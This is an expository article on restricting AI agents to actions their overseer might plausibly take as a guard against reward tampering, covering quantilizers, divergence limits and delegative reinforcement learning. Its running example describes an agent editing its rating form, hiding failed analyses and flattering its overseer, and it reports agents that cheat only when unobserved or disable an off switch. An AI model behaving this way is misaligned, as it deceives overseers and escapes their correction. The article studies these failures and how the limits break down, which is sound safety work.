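# Limiting an AI agent to actions its overseer might take, as a protection against tampering with oversight

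## The proposal and the argument behind it

Restricting an AI agent to actions its overseer might take is a proposed safeguard for systems that learn from human feedback. Such a system can earn good feedback by doing its task well, but also by influencing the person who judges the work or the machinery that records the judgment. The restriction is meant to block that influence. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a formal version in the late 2010s, and the computer scientist Michael Cohen and several co-authors later proposed a related scheme for language models.

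### Learning from an overseer's feedback

Reinforcement learning trains programs, called agents, to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible over time. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. This is difficult because the agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients so as to cure as many as possible. Each assignment is an action and each cure is a reward, and the doctor has to find out which treatment works while already treating people.

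A game's rules supply the reward, but most useful work has no built-in score, so a person has to provide one. This person, the overseer (also called the advisor, mentor, demonstrator or user), rates the agent's work, compares two pieces of it, or corrects it. Developers often use these judgments to train a second program, a reward model, which estimates what the overseer wants and scores the agent accordingly.

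In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discussed whether developers could simply tell an agent its goal. He said that a sentence such as "make the world better" has to enter the program somewhere, and that there is no clear way to turn it into a procedure for selecting actions that do what the sentence means. Language models do act on written instructions, so the difficulty is not absolute. But developers train them to do so partly with rewards, so the question of what the reward stands for still arises earlier, during training.

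The reward is only evidence of what the overseer wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would reflect how well the agent did the task. The two can differ even if the agent does nothing to cause it, because overseers get tired or misread results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper drawing on decades of automation research, stresses that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. It is more worrying when the agent itself makes the two rewards differ.

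Suppose a research assistant agent works for a small laboratory. During the week it searches the literature, runs analyses and looks after a shared folder, and on Friday it writes a status report. The overseer reads the report, perhaps opens a file or two, and enters a score from 0 to 10 on a rating form. A script then passes the score to the agent as that week's reward. The agent can raise the score by doing better research, but also by choosing which result to put first, omitting the analyses that failed, or altering the rating form. The overseer used to write these reports and can open every file that the agent can, so the overseer could take any of these actions too.

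### Kinds of tampering

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

*a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area),

and the designer sets *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, because diamonds are wanted and rocks are not. With one diamond and one rock on the grid, the best honest score is 1 per step. Now suppose the two settings *a* and *b* are themselves squares on the grid, and the agent can flip one by walking onto it. It flips *b* to +1, pushes in both objects, and collects 2 per step. This is tampering with the reward function, the program that turns the state of the world into a number. The research assistant would do the same by editing the script so that every form yields a 10.

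An agent can also leave that program alone and manipulate the feedback that trains it. In another version of the grid, the agent doesn't know at first which objects the user wants. It can ask an expert, who gives the correct answer, or a fool, who is happy with anything. An agent that takes all answers at face value will usually get more reward by asking the fool and then collecting everything. Everitt and colleagues also describe a hypothetical robot that finds rocks easier to gather than diamonds, so it asks its user a leading question that makes "rocks" the likely answer. For the research assistant, feedback tampering would include changing the entry on the rating form or flattering the overseer just before the rating is due.

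In the remaining kind of tampering, the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but controls the information that reaches it. When a person does the judging, a misleading report has this effect. If the assistant leaves out its failed analyses, the overseer honestly scores a false account of the week's work.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming a reward, where the agent exploits a badly chosen measure without interfering with how it is applied. For example, an assistant rewarded for the number of papers it summarises might pick the shortest ones. The distinction is fairly clear when a program computes the reward, but less clear when a human does, because a status report is both part of the agent's work and an influence on the person judging it. A broader definition of tampering suits that case better. It covers anything the agent does to change its feedback without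 doing the task better, including manipulating the overseer.

### Why a capable learner would tamper

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the observed reward. Altering the rating form meets both conditions. An agent might still not discover the opportunity or pursue it, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would do both.

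The argument starts from a thought experiment with assumptions that favour the designers. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera sees. Two explanations fit all the agent's past rewards: they matched the number on the box, or they matched the number in front of the camera. The best behaviour depends on which is right, so the agent has reason to find out, and the test is easy. It places a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which rules out the first explanation, so the agent turns to maximising the number the camera sees.

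The designers cannot fix this by sending better signals. Whatever message they send to show they are satisfied, the agent can conclude that sending the message was what satisfied them, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute that conclusion. In the laboratory, the box corresponds to the overseer's actual satisfaction with the research, and the camera to the number stored in the form. Changing the entry in a single week would be enough to tell the two apart. Cohen and colleagues also argue that an agent that wants a high reward forever can always use more resources to protect the source of that reward, including from people, and that this would put it in conflict with humanity.

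The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. First, the agent must be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment. Cohen's example is an agent talking with a depressed patient, which could hardly outdo a human therapist without being as good at guessing what lies behind the depression. Second, the agent must weigh what it would gain and lose by learning something new, and act rationally on the result. Third, it must not start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that the physical signal is the goal. Cohen thinks this will hold for agents that work in the real world, but it could easily fail for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, because "the world is a chess board" is a much simpler theory than one with a computer and a memory cell in it. Fourth,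 the experiment that separates the two hypotheses must be possible without much sacrifice. This becomes doubtful if the agent cares only about the next few steps, since even a short test then uses up much of that time. Fifth, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Sixth, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

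Critics of the argument's starting point say that a system trained with rewards need not be trying to get reward, any more than most people organise their lives around dopamine. Cohen replies that people have many innate drives that they did not learn through reward, so the comparison proves little. He also describes an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out where reward comes from in each new game and then pursue it, and having found that strategy useful, it would try it elsewhere. This is a good argument that a very capable learner will be able to reason about the source of its reward. It does not show that reward becomes the final aim of every such learner, because an agent could also treat reward as a clue to the task. There may still be a case for a safeguard, since nobody can tell in advance which kind of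 learner training will produce.

One response is to build agents that gain nothing by tampering. Everitt and colleagues propose, among other designs, an agent that evaluates plans by its current reward function and ignores later changes to it. Flipping the setting for rocks then has no benefit under the current function. Cohen objects that such an agent could still tamper with its inputs, and that the proposed remedy requires designers to give the agent a complete and correct model of its environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

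### The restriction and its four premises

The other response limits the agent's actions and leaves its incentives alone. In each situation, the agent considers only actions that the overseer might plausibly take there, and picks the one it expects to bring the most reward. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an explanatory essay with replies from Kosoy, describes a human and an AI with the same set of possible actions, as if both were pressing keys on one keyboard. The essay at first had the agent keep to actions it had seen the human perform. Kosoy replied that the agent instead keeps to actions that it is "fairly confident the human could do in this situation", and otherwise lets the human act. This difference matters because the agent must then predict conduct it has never observed. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), an announcement of Kosoy's work, reports that under certain assumptions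 her method guarantees that nothing ever tampers with the agent's reward or the advice it receives.

Limiting an agent to actions its overseer might take is different from having a person approve every action. Cohen's essay dismisses approval as nearly worthless against a very advanced agent, because such an agent would need to gain power through actions that look unsuspicious anyway. An overseer might well approve a four-thousand-line script without following it. The restriction would still rule the script out, because the overseer would never have written it. Cohen himself allows that his argument that an agent would tamper might not apply to one held close to human behaviour, because it would no longer explore as a rational learner should. A firm limit on actions would also undercut the assumption that the agent loses little by experimenting, since an assistant that may not touch the rating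 form cannot spend a week testing what happens when it does.

The case for the restriction rests on four premises.

1. The overseer's own plausible conduct does not corrupt oversight. Kosoy's *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (the initials stand for delegative inverse reinforcement learning) gives a mathematical example in which corrupting the overseer always takes at least one action that the overseer would never take. The premise is false if overseers sometimes undermine their own judgment, for instance by rewriting the rating form in the middle of a project or by slipping into the habit of scoring reports unread.

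2. That safety carries over to an agent choosing among the same actions for another purpose. An overseer who leaves a failed analysis out of a report may do it to save space, while the agent may do it for the score. A reader's comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes the danger as an unaligned intelligence "picking human-like behaviors that serve its purposes". The premise is false if actions that are harmless when the overseer picks them can mislead the overseer when the agent selects and combines them for their effect on the rating.

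3. The agent's estimate of what the overseer might do is right wherever the agent acts. The agent has only a limited record of human behaviour to learn from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a careful imitator in a new situation must give some probability to things the human would in fact never do, because it does not know enough to exclude them. The premise is false if the agent ever acts on the belief that the overseer might do something which the overseer would not do.

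4. What remains permitted is useful enough. The agent can still outperform the overseer, by choosing the best of the overseer's plausible actions every time where a person would do so only now and then. Cohen and colleagues expect their own scheme to allow "decently superhuman performance", and concede that ruling out radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. The premise is false if the work people want from the agent depends on actions that no overseer would think of taking.

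The safety claim follows from premises 1 to 3. The agent takes only actions that it believes the overseer might take, and that belief is correct (premise 3). Such actions leave oversight intact when the overseer takes them (premise 1) and still do when the agent takes them (premise 2). Premise 4 makes the result worth having, since an agent that does nothing never tampers either. It is also in tension with premise 3. If a designer requires more certainty before an action counts as plausible, a forbidden action is less likely to be allowed by mistake, but the research assistant may do fewer things.

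## What counts as an action the overseer might take

To apply the restriction, a designer has to turn "the overseer might do this" into a condition that a program can check. The condition is usually based on β(*a*), the probability that the overseer would take action *a* in the agent's current situation, and π(*a*), the probability that the agent takes it. Each version of the restriction limits how far π may depart from β. Some versions rule out tampering entirely if the overseer never tampers, and others only limit how often it happens. The restriction's effect also depends heavily on whether *a* stands for a single step or a whole plan.

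### Would, could and would approve

Under the proposal, an action counts if the overseer *would* take it, at least some of the time, in the situation at hand. In the laboratory, a rule based on what the overseer *could* do would exclude nothing, because the overseer can do anything the research assistant can, including edit the rating form.

An overseer may approve something they would never do, as with the four-thousand-line script. They may also leave a failed analysis out of a report late on a Friday, but object if an assistant proposed doing so. Approval is easier for the agent to influence than the overseer's habits are, because the agent chooses which proposals to make and how to describe them. But β depends on the situation, so an agent can still change what the overseer would do by changing the situation.

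Whether an action counts also depends on what the agent knows about the overseer. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al.) contrasts a weaker rule, which forbids an action only if the agent knows the overseer would never take it, with a stricter rule, which forbids an action unless the agent knows the overseer might take it. If the agent has little evidence about an action, the weaker rule allows it and the stricter rule forbids it. The two rules coincide when the agent knows β exactly. The definitions below assume that it does, although in practice it never will.

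### Five versions of the restriction

Suppose one of the week's analyses failed. The overseer would describe the failure in the main text of the report just under 60% of the time, move it to an appendix 30% of the time, mention it in a single line 8% of the time, and leave it out 2% of the time. About once in 100,000 weeks, the overseer would edit the rating form instead. Suppose also that each option has a higher expected rating than the one before it, so editing the form has the highest. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the choice of formula matters.

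The simplest version, strict support, lets the agent take any action that β gives a nonzero probability. One lapse in 100,000 weeks would then let the agent edit the form every week.

A threshold removes such rare actions. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), which concerns learning from a fixed record of past behaviour, the agent must give zero probability to any action for which β(*a*) is below a chosen ε. It can choose freely among the remaining actions, because a rule keeping its probabilities close to past behaviour would force it to act almost at random whenever that behaviour was almost random. In the laboratory, ε = 0.01 excludes editing the form but allows the agent to leave out the failed analysis every week.

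A ratio cap also limits how often the agent takes each action. It requires π(*a*) ≤ β(*a*)/*q* for every action, where *q* is between 0 and 1. With *q* = 0.01, the agent can take any given action at most 100 times as often as the overseer would.

A KL budget requires the agent to keep the KL divergence of π from β below a limit *b*. This divergence is an average over the agent's actions, calculated as the sum over all actions of π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*)). Cohen and colleagues explain it as the amount of evidence that an observer, unsure whether the agent or the overseer is acting, should expect to see for the agent when the agent is in fact acting. The unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm.

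Total variation distance is the amount of probability that the agent shifts from some actions to others, which equals half the sum of |π(*a*) − β(*a*)| over all actions *a*. A limit of 0.1 lets the agent shift up to ten percentage points of probability.

| Restriction | Condition | Highest permitted probability of editing the form |
|---|---|---|
| Strict support | π(*a*) = 0 whenever β(*a*) = 0 | 1 |
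| Support above ε = 0.01 | π(*a*) = 0 whenever β(*a*) < ε | 0 |
| Ratio cap, *q* = 0.01 | π(*a*) ≤ β(*a*)/*q* | 0.001 |
| KL budget of 4.6 nats | Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*)) ≤ 4.6 | about 0.46 |
| Total variation limit of 0.1 | ½ Σ \|π(*a*) − β(*a*)\| ≤ 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The KL budget is set at 4.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 100, to make the KL row comparable with the ratio cap. Both measures belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which are indexed by a parameter called the order (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*). At order 1 the divergence is the KL divergence, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio π(*a*)/β(*a*). The divergence never decreases as the order rises, so any policy that respects the ratio cap also respects the matching KL budget. But a policy can respect the KL budget and still far exceed the ratio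 cap. In the table, the KL budget allows a probability of 0.46, which is 460 times the 0.001 allowed by the ratio cap.

Rényi divergence of order 0 doesn't work as a formula for strict support, although it looks like a natural choice. It measures how much of the overseer's probability falls on actions that the agent sometimes takes. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post, points out that an agent can reduce this divergence to zero by giving nearly all its probability to the highest-scoring action and spreading a tiny remainder over every action the overseer might take. The agent is then in effect an unrestricted maximiser.

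An agent that obeys a threshold of ε also obeys a ratio cap with *q* = ε, because β(*a*)/ε is at least 1 for any action that passes the threshold, and no probability can exceed 1. Anything one can prove from the cap therefore holds for the threshold too.

### Quantilizers and the bound on harm

The ratio cap comes from work on quantilizers by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI. Her paper, which MIRI announced in November 2015, starts from the problem that an agent maximising an incomplete measure of success ignores anything the measure leaves out. For example, an agent told to win money on the stock market might accidentally cause a crash.

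A quantilizer ranks the actions the overseer might take by expected reward. It keeps the best ones, going down the list until the overseer's probability of taking one of them reaches a chosen fraction *q*. Then it picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as the overseer. With *q* = 1 it imitates the overseer, and as *q* approaches 0 it approaches always taking the best action the overseer might take.

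The bound on harm takes only a few lines. Each action that the quantilizer keeps has probability β(*a*)/*q*, because the kept actions have total probability *q* and dividing by *q* makes them sum to 1. Any action it drops has probability 0. (If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action gets something in between.) So π(*a*) ≤ β(*a*)/*q* for every action. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that an action does, with *c*(*a*) ≥ 0. The agent's expected harm is

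Σ π(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (β(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ β(*a*) *c*(*a*),

which is 1/*q* times the overseer's expected harm. Nobody needs to know what *c* is. The bound holds for every kind of harm at once, including kinds that the designers never thought of. The quantilizer also gets the most reward that the cap allows, since the best an agent can do under the cap is to raise the highest-scoring actions to their limits and drop the rest.

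For tampering, *c*(*a*) can be set to 1 if the action tampers and 0 if it does not. The bound then limits the agent to tampering at most 1/*q* times as often as the overseer does. With *q* = 0.01, the research assistant edits the rating form at most once in 1,000 weeks. The risk is small for a single report, but over 500 weeks the chance of at least one edit could reach about 39%, and one edit may be enough if the agent can use it to secure its future ratings. The cap protects well only if the overseer's rate of tampering is extremely low.

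The requirement that harm is never negative matters more for other purposes. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent maximises, and an implicit reward for everything the designer left out. Suppose the overseer's actions have an average implicit reward of at least −*k*. If the implicit reward can only subtract from performance, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus *k*/*q*, and no strategy that departs equally far from the overseer can guarantee more. But if the implicit reward can also be large and positive, only exact imitation of the overseer keeps a guarantee. For example, half of the overseer's actions might bring a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, but a quantilizer could end up choosing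 only from the harmful half.

Carey also shows why an agent should take only actions that the overseer might take. If the agent gives any probability to an action the overseer never takes, its worst-case performance has no lower limit, because the overseer's behaviour provides no evidence about how bad that action could be.

Carey's experiments were less clear-cut than the theory. They used three altered control tasks and games. In one, a simulated hopping robot got explicit reward for leaning forward, while the designer wanted it to stay up and move forward. Agents that maximised explicit reward did badly by the designer's measure in all three tasks. Quantilizers, which learned to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better. However, only a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, a car between two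 hills and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so the results did not follow the theory closely. One likely reason is that the trained programs only approximated true quantilizers.

Language model developers use best-of-*N* sampling, a close relative of quantilizing. The model writes *N* responses, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A given response can be picked only if it is among the *N*, which has probability at most *N* × β(*a*), so best-of-100 obeys the same cap as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that if the reward model is accurate only on typical responses, this method still allows reward hacking, where a response scores well without being good. It proposes lowering the scores of unusual responses without changing the sampling.

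There may not be much to gain from quantilizing a model of human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. Finding an action in the best 1% by plain sampling takes about 100 attempts on average. This is a fair objection to using quantilizers to increase capability, but it is weaker if the aim is to put a known limit on the harm from an optimiser that somebody would build anyway.

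### Random choice when the reward is corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied how well an agent does by choosing at random when some rewards are false, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two can differ in a corrupt state. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

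An agent that maximises observed reward will stand in the shower. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. If it cannot learn which states are corrupt, it seeks the observed value that seems to best indicate high true reward, and that value may occur in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues prove that both agents can lose nearly all the reward they could have had.

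Their quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Let *x* be the fraction of states that are corrupt, and set δ = 1 − √*x*. The average loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, is then at most

1 − (1 − √*x*)².

Everitt and colleagues assume that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward above δ. The list is therefore long, and the agent's chance of drawing a misleading state from it is at most *x*/(1 − δ), which equals √*x*. If it draws any other state, it gets a reward of at least 1 − √*x*. The loss is at most about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, but the limit rises to 0.53 if 10% are corrupt, so the protection depends heavily on corruption being rare. The proof also assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, which Everitt and colleagues say is seldom true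 in practice.

One experiment tested the idea on a small grid with several goal squares worth 0.9 and one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. Over 100 runs, Q-learning, a standard learning method, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. The quantilising agents had about the same observed reward, but true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77. Their results varied a lot between runs, as expected when an agent makes one random choice and sticks to it.

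This agent chooses among the high-reward states with equal probability and has no overseer to imitate, so the result supports random choice more than it supports human-like behaviour. A restriction based on the overseer would replace the assumption that few states are corrupt with the assumption that the overseer rarely visits them. The second assumption seems more plausible if tampering is easy and there are many ways to do it.

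It also matters whether an agent randomises over actions or over states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one. An agent that picks an action at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, but an agent that picks one of the two states at random will end up there half the time. Everitt and colleagues use a similar example to show why two common ways of adding randomness, which both work on actions, don't give comparable protection.

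### What KL and total variation limits leave open

A KL budget is attractive for safety because it rules out any action the overseer has zero probability of taking, however much reward the action would bring. If β(*a*) is exactly 0 and the agent gives *a* any probability at all, the ratio π(*a*)/β(*a*) is infinite, so the divergence is also infinite and exceeds any finite budget.

The direction of the comparison is essential. If the two policies are swapped, the KL divergence of β from π is infinite when the agent never takes an action that the overseer sometimes takes. Limiting this divergence would let the agent take actions the overseer never takes, as long as it also occasionally took every action the overseer does.

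The protection weakens quickly once β(*a*) is above 0. An agent that always takes an action the overseer would take with probability *p* has a KL divergence from β of ln(1/*p*) nats. This is 11.5 nats for one chance in 100,000 and 20.7 nats for one in a billion, so making an action ten thousand times rarer adds only 9.2 nats. Ruling an action out completely requires a probability of exactly zero, which a model that learns β from examples will seldom assign.

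*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* compares KL with the ratio cap using a Sudoku puzzle. Suppose that a human and an AI can both solve it, but by different methods, and that the AI's imitation of the human usually fails. A quantilizer based on that imitation will usually fail too, unless *q* is very small. The looser KL limit may let an agent solve the puzzle by making some ways of filling in the grid far more likely than the imitation does, but that same freedom leaves little assurance that the agent works as the human would.

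Total variation is much worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the policy with the most expected reward within a total variation limit takes an action more often than the base policy does, that action is reward-optimal. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy has raised the probability of an action that is not optimal. Moving a small amount of probability from that action to an optimal one would increase expected reward. Removing the probability reduces the distance from the base policy by that amount, and adding it to the optimal action increases the distance by no more than that, so the new policy is still within the limit. The original policy therefore did not have the most expected reward available.

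The theorem holds even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy human. The restriction is meant for settings where the reward-optimal action may well be tampering. When it is, an agent under a total variation limit uses all of its permitted deviation to tamper. Basing the limit on an overseer who would never edit the rating form provides no protection, since a limit of 0.1 still lets the agent edit it one week in ten. A sufficiently small KL budget forces the total variation to be small, by Pinsker's inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës review, but the KL divergence can be infinite even when the total variation is small.

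### Steps and whole plans

None of these formulas specifies what counts as one action. For a language model, it could be one token (a word or part of a word), one step such as sending a message, or a week's work.

Suppose that writing the Friday report involves ten choices, such as which result to put first, how to round a figure and whether to mention an outlier. At each choice, the overseer would take a certain option one time in twenty, given the choices already made. Any one of these options is harmless alone, but a report with all ten is badly misleading. A threshold of 0.01 on the overseer's probability at each step permits every one of them, so the agent may take all ten with certainty. Yet the overseer would produce that report with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³. If the agent always produces it, each step adds ln 20, or about 3 nats, to the agent's KL divergence from the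 overseer, for a total of about 30 nats.

| Unit | Restriction | Highest permitted probability of all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | Support above 0.01 | 1 |
| Each step | Ratio cap, *q* = 0.01 | 1 |
| Whole plan | Support above 0.01 | 0 |
| Whole plan | Ratio cap, *q* = 0.01 | about 1 in 10¹¹ |
| Whole plan | KL budget of 4.6 nats | about 1 in 6 |

A quantilizer that works step by step doesn't help here, because its cap on each step, 100 × 0.05, is above 1 and so limits nothing. Over ten steps, the permitted ratios can multiply up to 100¹⁰. Applied to the whole plan, the same cap raises the probability of the sequence from 1 in 10¹³ to at most 1 in 10¹¹, which is still negligible. This is why Carey treats a whole policy as the "action" when applying the theory to tasks with many steps. A KL budget protects much less well, even when applied to the whole plan, because the KL divergence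 needed to choose a plan grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the plan is.

A threshold on whole plans can instead block too much. Suppose the overseer made each of the ten choices by tossing a coin. Every possible report would then have probability 1 in 1,024, below the threshold of 0.01, so the agent could not write any of them, including the overseer's own. The problem is worse for long texts, because any exact wording is extremely unlikely. Thresholds therefore suit short steps with few options, while ratio caps can also handle whole plans. But a whole-plan cap blocks a report that combines ten unusual choices whether it is misleading or excellent, which makes the agent less capable.

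Describing plans more coarsely doesn't solve the problem either, because it can hide differences between what the agent and the overseer would do. "Writes a report on Friday" might have probability 0.95 for both, even if their reports have nothing in common. Van Erven and Harremoës show that, in general, merging outcomes into broader categories can never increase the divergence between two distributions and may reduce it to zero. A useful description has to keep any detail that could affect oversight.

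*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) criticises methods that limit the probability of each token for restricting a language model too much and making it perform worse. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to count the total KL divergence over a whole episode, because the figure per token can make a large departure look small. The ten-step report diverges by 3 nats per step, but if the same 30 nats were spread over a text of 1,000 tokens, the average would be only 0.03 per token. These positions are compatible, because a limit on each token can forbid a rare but harmless word and still let through a long sequence that the overseer would never write. The total matters more for preventing tampering, since a misleading report does its damage as a whole.

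### Where the limit applies

A designer can build the limit into the agent's policy, so that the agent chooses only among permitted actions, or let the agent choose freely and override forbidden choices. Both designs might produce the same behaviour at first, but an agent that keeps learning may respond to the override.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an agent learns to account for overrides depends on the learning method. Q-learning ignores overrides and learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep those that get the most reward, take overrides into account. In one experiment, a supervisor tested the agent's policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the agent cheated in the test. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation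 and cheat in the real task. In another experiment, evolution strategies learned to disable an off switch, but Q-learning did not.

An agent can accept a penalty if the reward is large enough. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with a fixed KL penalty per token, a sufficiently rewarding strategy outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning anything. They switched to a network that takes a total KL budget as an input and mixes its own policy with the base policy to stay within that budget. With this kind of limit, the agent has no filter to get around and no penalty to trade off against reward. It can still steer towards situations in which the overseer would do something that earns more reward, because the permitted actions change with the situation.

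## When an overseer's example rules out tampering: delegative reinforcement learning

Delegative reinforcement learning is Kosoy's attempt to prove a theorem from premise 1, that the actions an overseer might plausibly take leave oversight intact. The agent may hand any decision to the overseer, and it learns from the overseer's choices which actions are safe. If the overseer meets certain conditions, then as the agent plans further ahead, its chance of ever tampering approaches zero and its performance approaches the best possible.

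The theory went through several versions. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the overseer knew the environment and the reward, and the proof required the best action to be the one the overseer was most likely to take. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) let the agent observe the reward directly, required much less of the overseer, and covered corruption of the reward and the advice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) described the algorithm explicitly but left out corruption, which MIRI says was to save space.

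### Traps and the option to delegate

The environment has a finite number of states and actions, with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Each state has a reward between 0 and 1. A reward *n* rounds ahead counts for γⁿ times its face value, where γ is slightly below 1, and the agent's overall score is

(1 − γ) × Σ γⁿ × (reward in round *n*),

which also lies between 0 and 1. Roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter, so an agent with γ = 0.99 looks about 100 rounds ahead. Its regret is the expected score of the best possible policy minus its own expected score.

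A trap is a state that permanently destroys value. In Kosoy's example, an agent gets a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action *a*, but once it takes action *b*, its reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so any learning rule will do badly in at least one of them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

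Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that somebody resets the agent after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed this way eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is bad if the agent could edit its own rating form, because the overseer may be unable to correct the agent afterwards.

Kosoy therefore adds one more action, delegation. When the agent delegates, the overseer chooses an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees both the choice and the result.

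### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a list of *N* hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the overseer behaves in it. β*ₖ*(*a*) is the probability that the overseer would take action *a* in the current state if hypothesis *k* were true. The agent at first gives all the hypotheses equal probability, and then proceeds as follows.

1. At the start of each interval of *T* rounds, it draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current probabilities, and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This technique is called posterior sampling.
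2. Before taking an action *a*, it checks whether β*ₖ*(*a*) is above zero under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it takes the action. If β*ₖ*(*a*) is zero under even one of them, it delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities using the new state and, if it delegated, the overseer's choice.
4. It deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was acting on, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check in step 2, and delegates when none does.

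The check in step 2 combines the strict support version of the restriction with the cautious rule that forbids an action unless the agent knows the overseer might take it. Observations in other states can also rule out the hypotheses that kept an action forbidden.

Without the deletions in step 4, one far-fetched hypothesis could block a useful action indefinitely. But the agent may also delete the true hypothesis, and then nothing guarantees that its actions are safe. Kosoy shows that the chance of deleting the true hypothesis is at most η(*N* − 1), averaged over the hypotheses.

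### Corrupt states and the conditions on the overseer

In Kosoy's theory, a corrupt state makes the overseer's advice unreliable as well as the reward. For example, somebody may have deceived the overseer.

Kosoy handles this by changing the hypotheses. Each one specifies which states are corrupt, and the agent replaces those states with a single state that has zero reward and no exit. A corrupt state is then a trap, so the algorithm for avoiding traps needs no further changes. An agent that believes an action would corrupt its ratings expects zero reward after taking it, however high the ratings would be.

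The agent still has to find out which actions lead to corruption, and it learns this from the overseer. The theorem assumes that the first state is uncorrupt and that the following conditions hold in every uncorrupt state:

- Any action the overseer might take is certain to lead to another uncorrupt state.
- Any action the overseer might take preserves long-term value. It may waste a limited number of rounds, but it may not do permanent damage.
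- The overseer has a probability of more than ε of taking a nearly optimal action, meaning one whose cost is negligible even compared with a single round's reward.
- At least one nearly optimal action is certain to keep the state uncorrupt.

Kosoy calls such an overseer "locally ε-sane". In addition, any two hypotheses under which a situation is uncorrupt must assign it the same reward. The overseer does not have to be skilled. Even one who picks actions at random can qualify if the environment has no traps or corrupt states and every action leads back to the same state.

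The first state is uncorrupt, and so is every later one as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. Any action the agent takes itself has passed the check in step 2, so the overseer might really take it, and the first condition guarantees that the next state is uncorrupt. The same is true when the agent delegates.

This argument assumes premise 2 as well as premise 1. In the formalism, an action leads to the same states with the same probabilities no matter who takes it or why, so an action that is harmless when the overseer takes it is also harmless when the agent does. If a report would deceive the overseer when the agent writes it, the resulting state counts as corrupt, and the argument then requires that the overseer have no chance of writing that report in the same situation.

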